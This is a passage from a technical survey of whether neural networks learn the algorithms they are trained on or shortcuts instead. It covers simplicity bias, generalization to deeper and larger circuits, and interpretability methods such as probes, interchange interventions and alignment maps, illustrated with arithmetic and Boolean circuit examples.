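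The simplified transformer's weights show that it learned to compute matrix powers. For the standard transformer, the evidence is its outputs on unusual graphs, which rule out the degree shortcut but don't identify the steps it used instead. Selecting data this way also requires a measure of difficulty and a corresponding limit on what the network can solve, which most tasks lack.

### Does training favor small circuits?

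Multiplying degrees takes far fewer operations than computing matrix powers, so a preference for small circuits could favor the shortcut over the specified algorithm. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) argues that deep networks have this preference and find nearly the simplest algorithm that fits the data. This would be surprising, because no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit is much faster than trying every possibility.

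Jacot's theorem concerns residual networks, in which each layer adds its results to its input, as a transformer layer does. The networks approximate functions of real numbers, and a smaller permitted error ε requires a larger circuit. Jacot considers functions whose circuit size grows like 1/ε^γ. If γ is 3, for example, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

When γ is greater than 2, adding functions together takes at most a constant factor more computation than computing each separately. The set of functions that need less than a given amount of computation is then nearly convex, so a mixture of two functions in the set stays close to it. Jacot hopes this will help explain how gradual adjustments can find small circuits. He estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how quickly they improve with more data.

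He then defines a network's complexity R as the sum of the absolute values of its weights, counting a weight more if it affects the output more. A circuit of roughly R²/ε² gates can approximate the network, because most of the network's connections can be removed without changing the output by more than ε. Conversely, replacing AND with minimum, OR with maximum and NOT with negation turns a circuit into a network. The network's R grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's size and is lower for circuits with few layers.

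Minimizing R would therefore give a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, this one could have about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires the function to be continuous in a strong sense. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 can have a very small circuit, but networks need steeper and steeper slopes to approximate it more closely.

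Jacot does not prove that training minimizes R. He calls his result a first step and says the behavior of gradient descent still has to be worked out. His early investigations suggest that a network learns roughly one new subcircuit at a time. He adds that learning a composition of steps seems to require correlations between the intermediate steps and the output, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found for trees.

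Training doesn't always find a small circuit when one exists. Parity, for example, has small circuits, but methods that use noisy average gradients cannot learn it from uniform inputs.

Other researchers study simplicity through the order in which networks learn. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how, with small initial weights, the loss often alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops as the network becomes more complex. Researchers have proved this for linear networks and some two-layer networks, but not for deeper networks over the whole of training.

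This pattern also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that gradient descent in a two-layer linear network learns the components of a solution one at a time, from largest to smallest. An idealized version of Muon, a newer training method, learns them all at once. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) finds that Muon also learns one component at a time when each update uses a small batch of examples, because small batches add noise. Its mathematical analysis also covers linear networks, which cannot compute even XOR.

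Networks can also move from simpler rules to more complex ones as the amount of training data grows. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) models learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it leaves unexplained. For example, a shortcut might take 20 bits to describe and be wrong on 10 percent of examples, while the true rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 380 examples, and the true rule gives the shorter one beyond that. In the paper's partly synthetic experiments, the features that networks used changed in the order this model predicts.

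However, more data does not always remove a shortcut. The analysis by Ye and colleagues assumes unlimited random graphs, and the degree shortcut still remains if too many of those graphs exceed the network's limit.

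## Testing a network's outputs on deeper and larger circuits

The degree shortcut for graph connectivity scored almost perfectly on random graphs and failed on chains and cliques. A test exposes a shortcut only if its problems differ from the training problems in a way that makes the shortcut fail. With circuits, researchers can choose and measure that difference.

### Algorithmic generalization

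Ito and colleagues (2024) start from a set of basis elements, such as the digits 0 to 9, and operations that combine them, such as + and ×. Applying the operations repeatedly gives arbitrarily long expressions. A task assigns an answer to every expression, and the answer for a combined expression must follow from the answers for its parts. If the task is to find the last digit of the value, the answer for (2 + 3) is 5, so the answer for ((2 + 3) × 4) is the last digit of 5 × 4, which is 0.

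The network learns only from expressions drawn from a training distribution, then answers expressions drawn from a test distribution. Every basis element and operation in the test must also occur in training, because a network that has never seen × can't be expected to multiply. The network generalizes algorithmically if it answers a random test expression correctly with probability greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error. A stronger definition requires this, with ε always small, for every pair of training and test distributions that meets the condition on basis elements and operations.

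No experiment can check the strong form, because there are infinitely many pairs. The basic form can be too easy to satisfy, because it amounts to ordinary test accuracy when the test and training distributions are the same. A result therefore means little unless we know how the two distributions differ.

Ito and colleagues call this difference circuit divergence and identify five properties. In each row of the table, the named property changes and the other four stay the same.

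| Property | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | (3 + 4) × 2 | (3 + 4) × (2 + 5) |
| Depth | (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) | ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4 |
| Degree | (x × y) + z | (x × y) × z |
| Sampled numbers | 2 + 3 | 62 + 93 |
| Number of variables | (x × y) + x | (x × y) + z |

An older measure, maximum compound divergence, is a single number that compares how often each combination of operations occurs in training and in the test. Ito and colleagues prefer to measure the circuit's properties separately because a single number can't show whether a network fails on depth or on size.

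Changing the sampled numbers between training and testing can violate the definition's requirement that training cover every basis element. The test example 62 + 93 violates it if the basis elements are whole numbers and training never includes 62, but meets it if the basis elements are digits.

### Varying depth and size separately

With two-input gates, a formula that combines n numbers has n − 1 gates, but its depth depends on how the parentheses group the numbers. Sixteen numbers need 15 gates, and the depth can be anything from 4 for a balanced formula to 15 for a chain. A formula of depth 6 can have between 6 and 63 gates. The test formulas can therefore be deeper than the training formulas with the same number of gates, or have more gates at the same depth.

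| Split | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | 15 gates, depth 4 to 6 | 15 gates, depth 10 to 15 |
| Size alone | Depth 6, 6 to 20 gates | Depth 6, 40 to 63 gates |

In a fully parenthesized expression, every gate adds two parentheses and an operator. All expressions in the depth split therefore have 61 tokens, so input length can't explain a drop in accuracy. In the size split, training expressions have at most 81 tokens and test expressions have at least 161, so a network might fail only because it was never trained on the later positions. Adding blank tokens to the shorter expressions would train those positions, but blank tokens can also give a transformer extra computation.

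If every gate is an addition, the network can ignore the parentheses and add the digits in any order, so depth makes no difference. The expressions therefore need both + and ×, in the same proportions in training and in the test.

Multiplication makes some answers more common than others. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 27 have a product that ends in 0. Nineteen of these pairs include a 0, and the other eight combine a 5 with 2, 4, 6 or 8. The product of four random digits ends in 0 about 55 percent of the time, and the product of eight about 83 percent. In balanced expressions where each gate is + or × with equal probability, the answer is 0 about 19 percent of the time at depth 1, 27 percent at depth 2 and 33 percent at depth 3.

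A network that always answers 0 would therefore seem to improve as the problems get deeper. Ito and colleagues (2026) list chance as 10 percent for a task of this kind because there are ten possible answers. Their network made no errors, so the baseline doesn't affect its result, but a score of 25 percent could look like partial success even though always answering 0 would score higher. Researchers can avoid this by using the same number of test problems for each final answer, or by reporting how often the most common answer occurs at each depth.

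### Longer numbers and more numbers

Adding two longer numbers and adding more numbers of the same length both make the input longer, but they test different things. Suppose a network has learned to add two eight-digit numbers. A circuit that works on decimal digits needs twice as many columns to add two 16-digit numbers. Each column still receives a carry of 0 or 1 and adds up to at most 19, so the network has to repeat familiar steps more often.

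With three numbers, a column can add up to 29 and the carry can be 2. With k numbers, the carry can be as large as k − 1, so eleven numbers can produce a two-digit carry of 10. Training on pairs doesn't include the steps a network needs to add all the numbers column by column. The network can avoid the new carries by adding the numbers two at a time, but then it has to store a partial sum and use it as an input, which training on single sums doesn't teach either.

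| Change in the test | One gate adds two whole numbers | Gates work on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | Same circuit, new input values | Larger and deeper circuit, same carries |
| More numbers | Larger and deeper circuit | Larger circuit, with larger carries or stored partial sums |

A test on long numbers may not require long computations. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. Suppose a network works out each carry from the three columns to the right and assumes no carry when all three add up to 9. It gets any given column wrong about once in 2,000 sums, so it answers more than 99 percent of random 20-digit sums correctly, but it fails on 99,999 + 1. To test depth, researchers have to choose problems with long runs of carries, because random numbers rarely produce them.

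### Algorithmic task capture

A split between smaller training problems and larger test problems covers only two ranges of sizes, but an algorithm should work at every size. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) define success by how well the network performs as problems keep growing. Unlike Ito and colleagues' definition, theirs also lets the network train on some of the larger problems.

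The network first trains on a fixed number of problems of size up to T₀. For a larger size T, it may then train on at most C log(T/T₀) more problems of size up to T, where C is a constant. The network has captured the task if, for every small error rate δ, T₀, C and the initial number of problems can be chosen so that it answers random problems of every size T ≥ T₀ correctly with probability greater than 1 − δ.

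Under this rule, each doubling of the size allows the same number of new examples. If going from size 16 to 32 takes 1,000 examples, then going from 16 to 1,024, which is six doublings, may take 6,000. Davidovich and Ringel considered a fixed number of extra examples too strict, because attention spreads over more positions as the input grows, and even a network with a correct method may need some adjustment. They also rejected budgets that grow as a power of T, because these might let the network learn the task again at each size.

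They trained transformers on six tasks and measured how many extra examples each increase in size required.

| Task | Evidence of capture? |
|---|---|
| Finding what followed an earlier copy of the current token | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes |
| Finding a three-token string | Yes on average, but single runs varied |
| Shortest path between two nodes | No |
| Maximum flow through a network | No |
| Parsing with a context-free grammar | No |

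For shortest paths and maximum flow, the number of extra examples grew at an increasing rate, even in transformers with 40 layers. The positive results are less certain, because the definition covers every larger size, while the sizes tested spanned a factor of at most about 300. A curve that looks logarithmic over that range could still bend upward at larger sizes.

Their main theoretical result limits which tasks a transformer of fixed depth and unlimited width can capture. A network that has captured a task is an algorithm for that task, so it has a running time. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network's output is a weighted sum of comparisons between the new input and each training example. Estimating one comparison takes about T³ steps, and the number of examples grows only logarithmically, so the whole calculation takes little more than T³ steps. If every method that solves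 most random instances of a task needs more time, say T⁴ steps, the transformer cannot capture that task.

With a further assumption about how closely finite networks approximate infinite ones, the limit falls to about T². Davidovich and Ringel say this explains the failure on parsing, but the explanation requires that no faster method can parse most random strings. The limit doesn't explain the failure on shortest paths, which ordinary algorithms find within T² steps. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge that transformers may still fail to learn a task below the limit.

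Capture uses only one measure of difficulty. A graph with more nodes usually needs a circuit that is both larger and deeper, so if a network fails to capture shortest paths, we can't tell whether size or depth caused the failure.

### Language models since 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) was an influential early test of language models on deeper and wider computations. It described long multiplication, a logic puzzle and an optimization problem as computation graphs, which resemble circuits but can have more complex operations at each node. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

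Training on written-out steps didn't help with deeper or wider graphs, and neither did continuing for much longer, to 420,000 training steps at a cost of $50,000. Some of the models' wrong answers were partly right. In 63 × 48 = 3,024, the last digit depends only on 3 × 8, and the first must be 2 or 3 because the product lies between 60 × 40 and 70 × 50. Dziri and colleagues used such correlations to predict which digits the models would get right without the full calculation, and the models' answers matched the predictions.

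Dziri and colleagues also checked each written step against the graph. For four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came after at least one wrong step, so scoring only the answers would have missed these errors. They suggest that the models had memorized many products from their original training data, but they couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the activations.

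Some researchers argue that failures on deeper and larger circuits may be hard to avoid because errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability 0.01, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37 percent. This argument assumes that the error rate per step stays above zero and that the network rarely recovers from a mistake. It doesn't apply to a network that computes every gate exactly, and it is weaker for one that checks its work.

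To teach the steps more effectively, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on single-digit products, carries, digit extraction and joining digits before combining these into full multiplications. They report that training this way significantly improves generalization.

Reasoning models from 2025 do much better than GPT-4 did, but their performance varies with the type of algorithm. For *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had competitive programmers write more than 3,000 new problems covering 27 algorithms, each requiring only one. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 92 percent on problems that need no optimization, such as brute-force search, 69 percent on those that need a locally best choice at each step, and 49 percent on those that need a globally best solution, as in dynamic programming. Most of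 the other models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and o3, declined similarly. A problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct, so single-attempt scores may be lower.

Sun and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards solutions to individual problems without teaching the ideas behind an algorithm. They also found that models working on the globally optimized problems sometimes abandoned a correct approach partway. Dynamic programming, one of Dziri and colleagues' three tasks, has remained relatively difficult. But the categories in *AlgBench* differ in many ways besides circuit depth and size. The scores don't show how quickly a model's accuracy falls as the circuits for one kind of problem get deeper, and they cover only models available by January 2026.

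### What a perfect score establishes

A network with error rate p passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/N. After N tests without an error, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/N. For example, the transformer that Ito and colleagues trained in 2026 on circuits of depths 1 and 2 answered all 100 problems correctly at each depth from 3 to 30. With the same confidence, its error rate is below about 3 percent at each of those depths. Pooling all 2,800 problems limits its average error rate across those depths to about 0.1 percent, but gives no limit at depth 31.

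A network can also have a low error rate without computing the right function. The AND of 64 bits is 1 for only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A network that always outputs 0 would almost certainly pass a billion random tests, because the chance that they include that input is about 1 in 18 billion. This network has not learned AND, but the 3/N rule still holds because its error rate is tiny.

Random tests can miss errors inside deep Boolean formulas because a gate can hide a wrong input. An AND gate with one input of 0 outputs 0 even if its other input is wrong. In a balanced formula of random AND and OR gates with random input bits, a wrong value changes the output of each gate it reaches with probability one half, so an error ten levels below the output changes the answer in only about 1 in 1,000 cases. Addition modulo 10 doesn't hide errors this way, because changing one operand always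 changes the sum.

Knowing something about the network's structure can make a few tests conclusive. Suppose we know that changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, as in any circuit of AND and OR gates. Then 65 tests are enough to confirm that the network computes the AND of 64 bits. One test checks that the output is 1 when every bit is 1, and the other 64 check that it is 0 when exactly one bit is 0. Any other input has more zeros, so its output must also be 0.

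Without such knowledge, comparing two functions can be very hard. If we join the outputs of two Boolean circuits with an XOR gate, the new circuit outputs 1 on exactly the inputs where the two disagree. Finding out whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some circuits.

Polynomials are much easier to compare. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree with probability at most d/S if we choose each variable independently and uniformly from a set of S numbers in the field. With one variable, this holds because their difference has at most d roots.

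For example, (x1 + x2)(x3 + x4) differs from x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3 by the missing term x2x4. If we choose each variable at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999, the two agree only when x2 or x4 is 0, which happens in just under 0.2 percent of cases, within the lemma's limit of 2/1,000. The probability that ten random tests all miss the difference is less than 1 in 10²⁶. For an arbitrary function, ten passes show only that the error rate is probably below 26 percent.

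The lemma doesn't help if the network accepts only bits. As a polynomial, the AND of 64 bits is the product x1x2…x64, which has degree 64. When each variable can only be 0 or 1, the lemma's upper bound on the probability that a random test misses a difference is 64/2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With numbers from 0 to 999,999, a single random test would almost certainly distinguish the product from the constant 0. An arithmetic circuit accepts such inputs, but nothing determines what a network trained on bits should output for an input of 5.

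A more basic obstacle is that the lemma applies only when both functions are polynomials of known degree. A network of L layers whose only nonlinear operation is squaring computes a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ, so the lemma would apply to it if its arithmetic were exact. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and a standard transformer uses exponentials and division. There is no known general reason to expect a trained network of either kind to compute a low-degree polynomial, even if it matches one on every test. Ito and colleagues propose polynomial identity testing, which asks whether two expressions define the same polynomial, as a task for networks. The lemma can be used to produce reliable labels for that task, but not to certify the network that performs it.

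### Whether computation tracks the circuit's cost

Researchers can also measure how much computation a network uses, which gives evidence about its algorithm without requiring them to interpret its activations. If the network follows a circuit, this amount should grow with the circuit's size if the network evaluates gates one at a time, or with the circuit's depth if it evaluates them in parallel.

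In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens five openly available language models wrote while solving twelve algorithmic tasks. Each problem contained a list of 10 to 100 items, and the models could not use external tools. The researchers ranked the tasks by average token count and by worst-case running time. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.01 to 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

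One of the models needed more tokens to reach 50 percent accuracy on sorting 80 items than on subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, even though sorting takes about n log n steps and subset sum is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues point out that a sorted list is a long answer with many chances for error, and that models can often solve subset sum without a full search. When they tried to predict each task's difficulty for the models from three rankings, answer length received about half the weight and worst-case running time received between 0 and 20 percent.

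However, worst-case running time is a poor substitute for the amount of computation a specific circuit requires. It describes how computation grows with input size on the hardest inputs, while these models solved randomly generated problems of moderate size. The weak correlation shows that token counts don't follow textbook complexity classes, but they may still follow the number of steps in whatever method a model used.

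*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) used tasks more closely related to circuits. Its looped transformers set the number of repetitions separately for each token. The loss penalizes computation, so extra repetitions have to improve the answers. One task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with 3 to 16 operators. The models learned to use more repetitions for expressions with more operators, without difficulty labels. Expressions with more operators are usually also deeper, so this result doesn't show whether the number of repetitions depended on size or depth.

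On a benchmark of 23 classical algorithms, the models also used more computation for larger inputs, but their accuracy dropped sharply at sizes absent from training, even sizes between two they had trained on. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned separate solutions for particular sizes. Computation that grows with input size is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm.

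The relationship disappeared on school mathematics word problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that includes harder versions with one or two extra clauses. One model's accuracy fell from 46 percent on the main version to 24 percent with one extra clause and 6 percent with two, but its average number of repetitions stayed at about six.

The amount of extra computation also reflects different things depending on whether the model sets it in advance or as it runs. In a task that requires listing everything a given node in a graph depends on, one version set the number of repetitions in advance, and that number mostly reflected how many edges left a node, which is visible in the input. Another version determined after each repetition whether to continue, and its number of repetitions was more closely related to the progress of a graph search, such as how deep the search had gone. The two versions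 performed about equally well.

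## Comparing a network's internal steps with the gates

Measuring how much computation a network uses doesn't show which steps it carries out. To identify those steps, researchers compare the network's internals with the edges and gate values of a target circuit. The small circuit for (a AND b) OR c illustrates how their methods differ. Its four edges run from a and b to the AND gate, and from the AND gate and c to the OR gate.

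### Attention weights and edges

We can write a circuit's edges as an adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever one node feeds another. Every token in the expression except the parentheses is a node of the circuit. The table shows the matrix's rows for the two gates. The rows for a, b and c contain only zeros because nothing feeds those nodes.

| Receives from: | a | AND | b | OR | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
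| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A transformer's attention weights form a similar table, showing how much weight each position places on every other position. Ito and colleagues (2024) propose measuring the distance between the two tables. A small distance would suggest that the network moves information along the circuit's edges. They also propose adding this distance to the loss, so that training favors attention weights that match the edges. They illustrate the idea with a diagram, not with measurements from a trained network.

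This comparison requires choosing which attention weights to use, because a transformer has several layers, each usually with several attention heads that apply separate sets of weights in parallel. A head's weights for one position add up to 1, so the closest they can come to the AND row is ½ on a and ½ on b.

Even that match would not show which operation the network applies. With these weights, the head outputs the average of the two bits, which is 0, ½ or 1. Without any change to the attention weights, the small network that follows can compute AND by responding only to 1, OR by responding to anything above 0, or XOR by responding only to ½.

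Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to where information comes from, because the vector at each position changes from layer to layer. After the first layer, the position of a may also hold information about b and c, so a later head that attends to it may pick up all three. Later layers may not use that head's output. If the loss penalizes attention weights that differ from the circuit's edges, a close match may show only that training reduced the penalty.

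### Reading a gate's value with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a gate's value from a network's activations, without changing the network. For the AND gate, they would run the network on different values of a, b and c, record the activations of one layer, and label each record with the correct value of a AND b. The probe is often a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

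If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to determine the gate's value, but the probe itself may be computing that value from the gate's inputs. For example, if a layer contains only copies of the bits a and b, a probe can compute a AND b by adding them and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5, even though the network hasn't computed it. The same kind of probe is more informative for an XOR gate, because comparing a weighted sum of two bits with a single threshold can't give their XOR. If the probe can read a XOR b from the layer, the network must have done more than copy the bits.

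A network can also compute a value without using it. Suppose we take a working network and add a unit that computes a AND b but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the value perfectly from this unit, yet removing the unit would not change the network's output. Trained networks rarely contain units this clearly disconnected, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that nothing guarantees that the information a probe finds plays a causal role in the network's behavior.

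A probe's failure is inconclusive too. The network may encode the gate's value in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

### Interchange interventions

To test whether a network uses a value, researchers change the value and observe the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They record an internal value during the source run, substitute it for the corresponding value during the base run, and let the base run continue. They make the same swap in the target circuit to predict the network's output.

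| Run of the circuit | a, b, c | Value of the AND gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with the source's AND value | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs normally give 1, but the circuit predicts 0 after the swap, because the AND gate's value is now 0 and c is still 0 in the base input. Suppose we think one unit in the network carries the AND gate's value. If swapping that unit's activation changes the network's output to 0, the unit has behaved like the gate. If the output stays at 1, the network may not use the unit, or the unit may carry the final answer.

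Other choices of base and source would be less informative. If c is 1 in the base, the circuit outputs 1 whatever the AND gate's value is. The swap should change the output for only 12 of the 64 ordered pairs of inputs, so a network that ignored the unit would match the circuit on the other 52.

An alignment assigns some of the network's activations to each gate. Under a given alignment, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every gate and every ordered pair of inputs, swapping the gate's activations has the effect the circuit predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the circuit's prediction. Stricter tests also swap the activations for several gates at once, each from its own source input.

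Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. For the addition of two 8-bit numbers, the 65,536 inputs form about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample. A high score is then hard to interpret unless they also report how many of the swaps should have changed the output.

An alignment simplifies the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of simplification combines three operations: leaving out variables, merging groups of variables into one, and treating different values as the same. For example, we might ignore most of a layer, treat 20 of its units as one gate, and count every pattern of activations on one side of a threshold as a 1. The paper also points out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, which is impossible with the weather, a brain or an economy.

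### A network with perfect outputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes AND correctly but fails some interchange interventions. The target circuit copies each input bit to an intermediate variable and then applies AND to the two copies. One of the network's two units computes 0.45p + 0.05q from the input bits p and q, and the other computes 0.05p + 0.5q. The network outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1.

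The outputs are right for all four inputs. The table shows a swap of the first unit. The circuit predicts 1 for this swap because the source has p = 1 and the base has q = 1.

| Run of the network | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Base 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Source 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Base with the source's first unit | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |

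The swap fails because each unit also receives a little of the other bit. For the input 1, 1, these small contributions bring the sum above 1, but the swap removes them. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 cases, and the network disagrees with the circuit in 6 of them. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 81.25 percent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because swaps that had no effect would score 75 percent.

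Geiger and colleagues then trained the network by making a swap, comparing the network's output with the circuit's prediction, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. A single update raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold to about 0.95. All 32 swaps then gave the predicted output, and the network still computed AND correctly.

This method can replace training on the correct value of every gate. The loss constrains only the effect that the assigned activations should have, so the network can encode a gate's value in any way that produces this effect. If the loss is zero for all pairs, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. In larger experiments with images, written commands and pairs of sentences, the method did better on both generalization tests and interchange interventions than two other ways of using the same target model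 in training.

The example also shows that a test score below 100 percent doesn't establish whether a network follows the circuit imprecisely or uses a different method. No input produces the activations 0.45 and 0.50 together, so the original network fails only in states it never reaches in normal use. Someone could reasonably describe it as following the circuit with a little interference between the two copies.

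### Transformers that add and subtract

For tasks larger than a single gate, researchers may not know which circuit to test. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out a candidate algorithm by examining trained networks, then tested it with interventions. They trained 46 small transformers, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They tested each model on a million problems, and 29 of the models gave fewer than ten wrong answers.

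Long runs of carries were the main difficulty. An earlier one-layer model got about 99 percent of additions right but gave 901 for 555 + 446. It could carry from one column to the next, but not through several columns in a row. Quirke and colleagues therefore added many problems with long carries to the training data. Every training step used new problems, and there are ten billion possible additions of two five-digit numbers, so the networks could not have memorized the answers.

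The models write the leftmost digit of the answer first, although it can depend on a carry from the rightmost column. In the algorithm that Quirke and colleagues propose, each column first produces the sum of its digits without the carry, and a carry value of 0, 1 or "uncertain". The carry value is uncertain if the digits add up to 9. The three values correspond to the "clear", "set" and "propagate" columns in a carry-lookahead adder, and they combine by the same rule.

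| 555 + 448 | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without carrying, last digit only | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Carry from this column's digits | Uncertain | Uncertain | 1 |
| Carry after combining with columns to the right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The carry out of the hundreds column supplies the leading 1, so the answer is 1,003.

Subtraction works the same way, with borrows. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does. If the leftmost column borrows, the answer is negative, and the network uses the digits of the reversed subtraction. A model that handles both addition and subtraction also needs to read the operator and the sign of the answer.

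Quirke and colleagues first searched each model for parts that could perform these sub-tasks, where a part is an attention head or a small network at one token position. Each candidate had to attend to the right digits and come after any part whose result it needed. They then disabled each candidate to see whether the expected kinds of errors appeared. In all 27 accurate models that could add, the search found every required sub-task in a valid order.

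Next, they ran interchange interventions on four of the models. When they swapped activations between problems that differed in the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed. Control swaps that left the deciding carry the same did not change that digit. They also moved the incoming carry signal gradually from one value to the other, and the network's output jumped from one digit to the next. These tests are much stronger evidence for the carry steps than high accuracy alone, because they show how the internal values affect the output.

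Another test checked whether the parts the researchers had found were enough for the model to do addition. In a five-digit addition model, they kept those 48 of 152 parts and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. The model retained 94 percent of its original accuracy, or 62 percent when the replacement activations came from different problems. When they kept 48 random parts instead, accuracy fell to zero in both versions.

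In the same test on subtraction, a six-digit model with only the identified parts retained about half its accuracy on problems with positive answers and 37 percent on those with negative answers. Restoring about ten attention heads in the last layer raised both figures to at least 94 percent. The earlier search had missed these heads because several of them delivered the same borrow, so disabling one at a time had little effect.

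The accurate models shared an algorithm but implemented it differently. The same sub-task could be in different attention heads in different models, and sometimes two heads shared it. Some models also computed a simpler carry value that the algorithm doesn't need. Models for longer numbers had more redundancy and computed the final carry slightly later. Three heads delivered the borrow in the six-digit model that did both addition and subtraction, but only one did in the eight-digit model. A search for one fixed arrangement of parts would therefore have missed the common algorithm.

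The evidence is less complete for some steps. Quirke and colleagues showed that the correct carry reaches the answer, but they did not show that any particular head selects the column that determines this carry. They tested only four models in depth, and several results come from a single training run. They do not claim that large language models add this way.

### Comparing subtasks without a target circuit

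*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes a method for testing whether a model relies on the same connections for different versions of a task. Unlike the search for adder parts, this method doesn't require a list of sub-tasks. "Circuit" in the title means a subnetwork of the model, not a target circuit.

The method disables one connection at a time and scores its importance by the average change in performance. Sun scores the connections separately for each version of the task and compares the resulting rankings. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A higher average correlation between versions means a more stable model.

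Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 connections under this definition. Sun first tested it on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings fell into about five groups, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the sum stays the same. The different rankings suggest that the model had not learned a single method for both orders.

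The second test ran phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only NOT and one bit does not change its value. For example, NOT (NOT 1) has the same value as NOT NOT 1. But adding parentheses often changed the model's answer and reduced its performance by 40 percent. The model also relied on significantly different connections when there were parentheses.

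Parentheses can change the value of an expression that contains both AND and NOT. For example, (NOT 0) AND 0 is 0, while NOT (0 AND 0) is 1. The model again relied on different connections with and without parentheses, but this time adding them had little effect on its accuracy. The results were similar when Sun included OR. He interprets the difference in connections as a failure for expressions that contain only NOT, but as appropriate for the others because parentheses can change the order of operations.

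That interpretation is debatable, because a general method for evaluating formulas could use the same parts of the network wherever the parentheses are, just as one computer program can evaluate every formula. If researchers count different connections as a failure in one case and a success in the other, they need to know in advance what a good method would do, which they can't learn from the measure itself.

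The importance scores also don't show what any connection computes. Sun acknowledges that different subnetworks can carry out the same algorithm, as the adders did. Disabling connections one at a time can miss redundant ones. Low stability is therefore a reason to check whether a model uses separate methods, but it doesn't prove that it does. High stability doesn't show that the model's steps match a given circuit.

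### The choice of alignment

Interchange interventions test individual gates, but the result depends on how researchers match activations to gates. If the network spreads a gate's value over many units, swapping any one unit will not swap the value. Researchers therefore often learn an alignment map, which transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and then reverse the transformation. If the map is a rotation, for instance, a coordinate can be a weighted sum of all the units. Distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the map until the swaps give the outputs that the circuit predicts.

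If the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as text strings can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
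- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct outputs.

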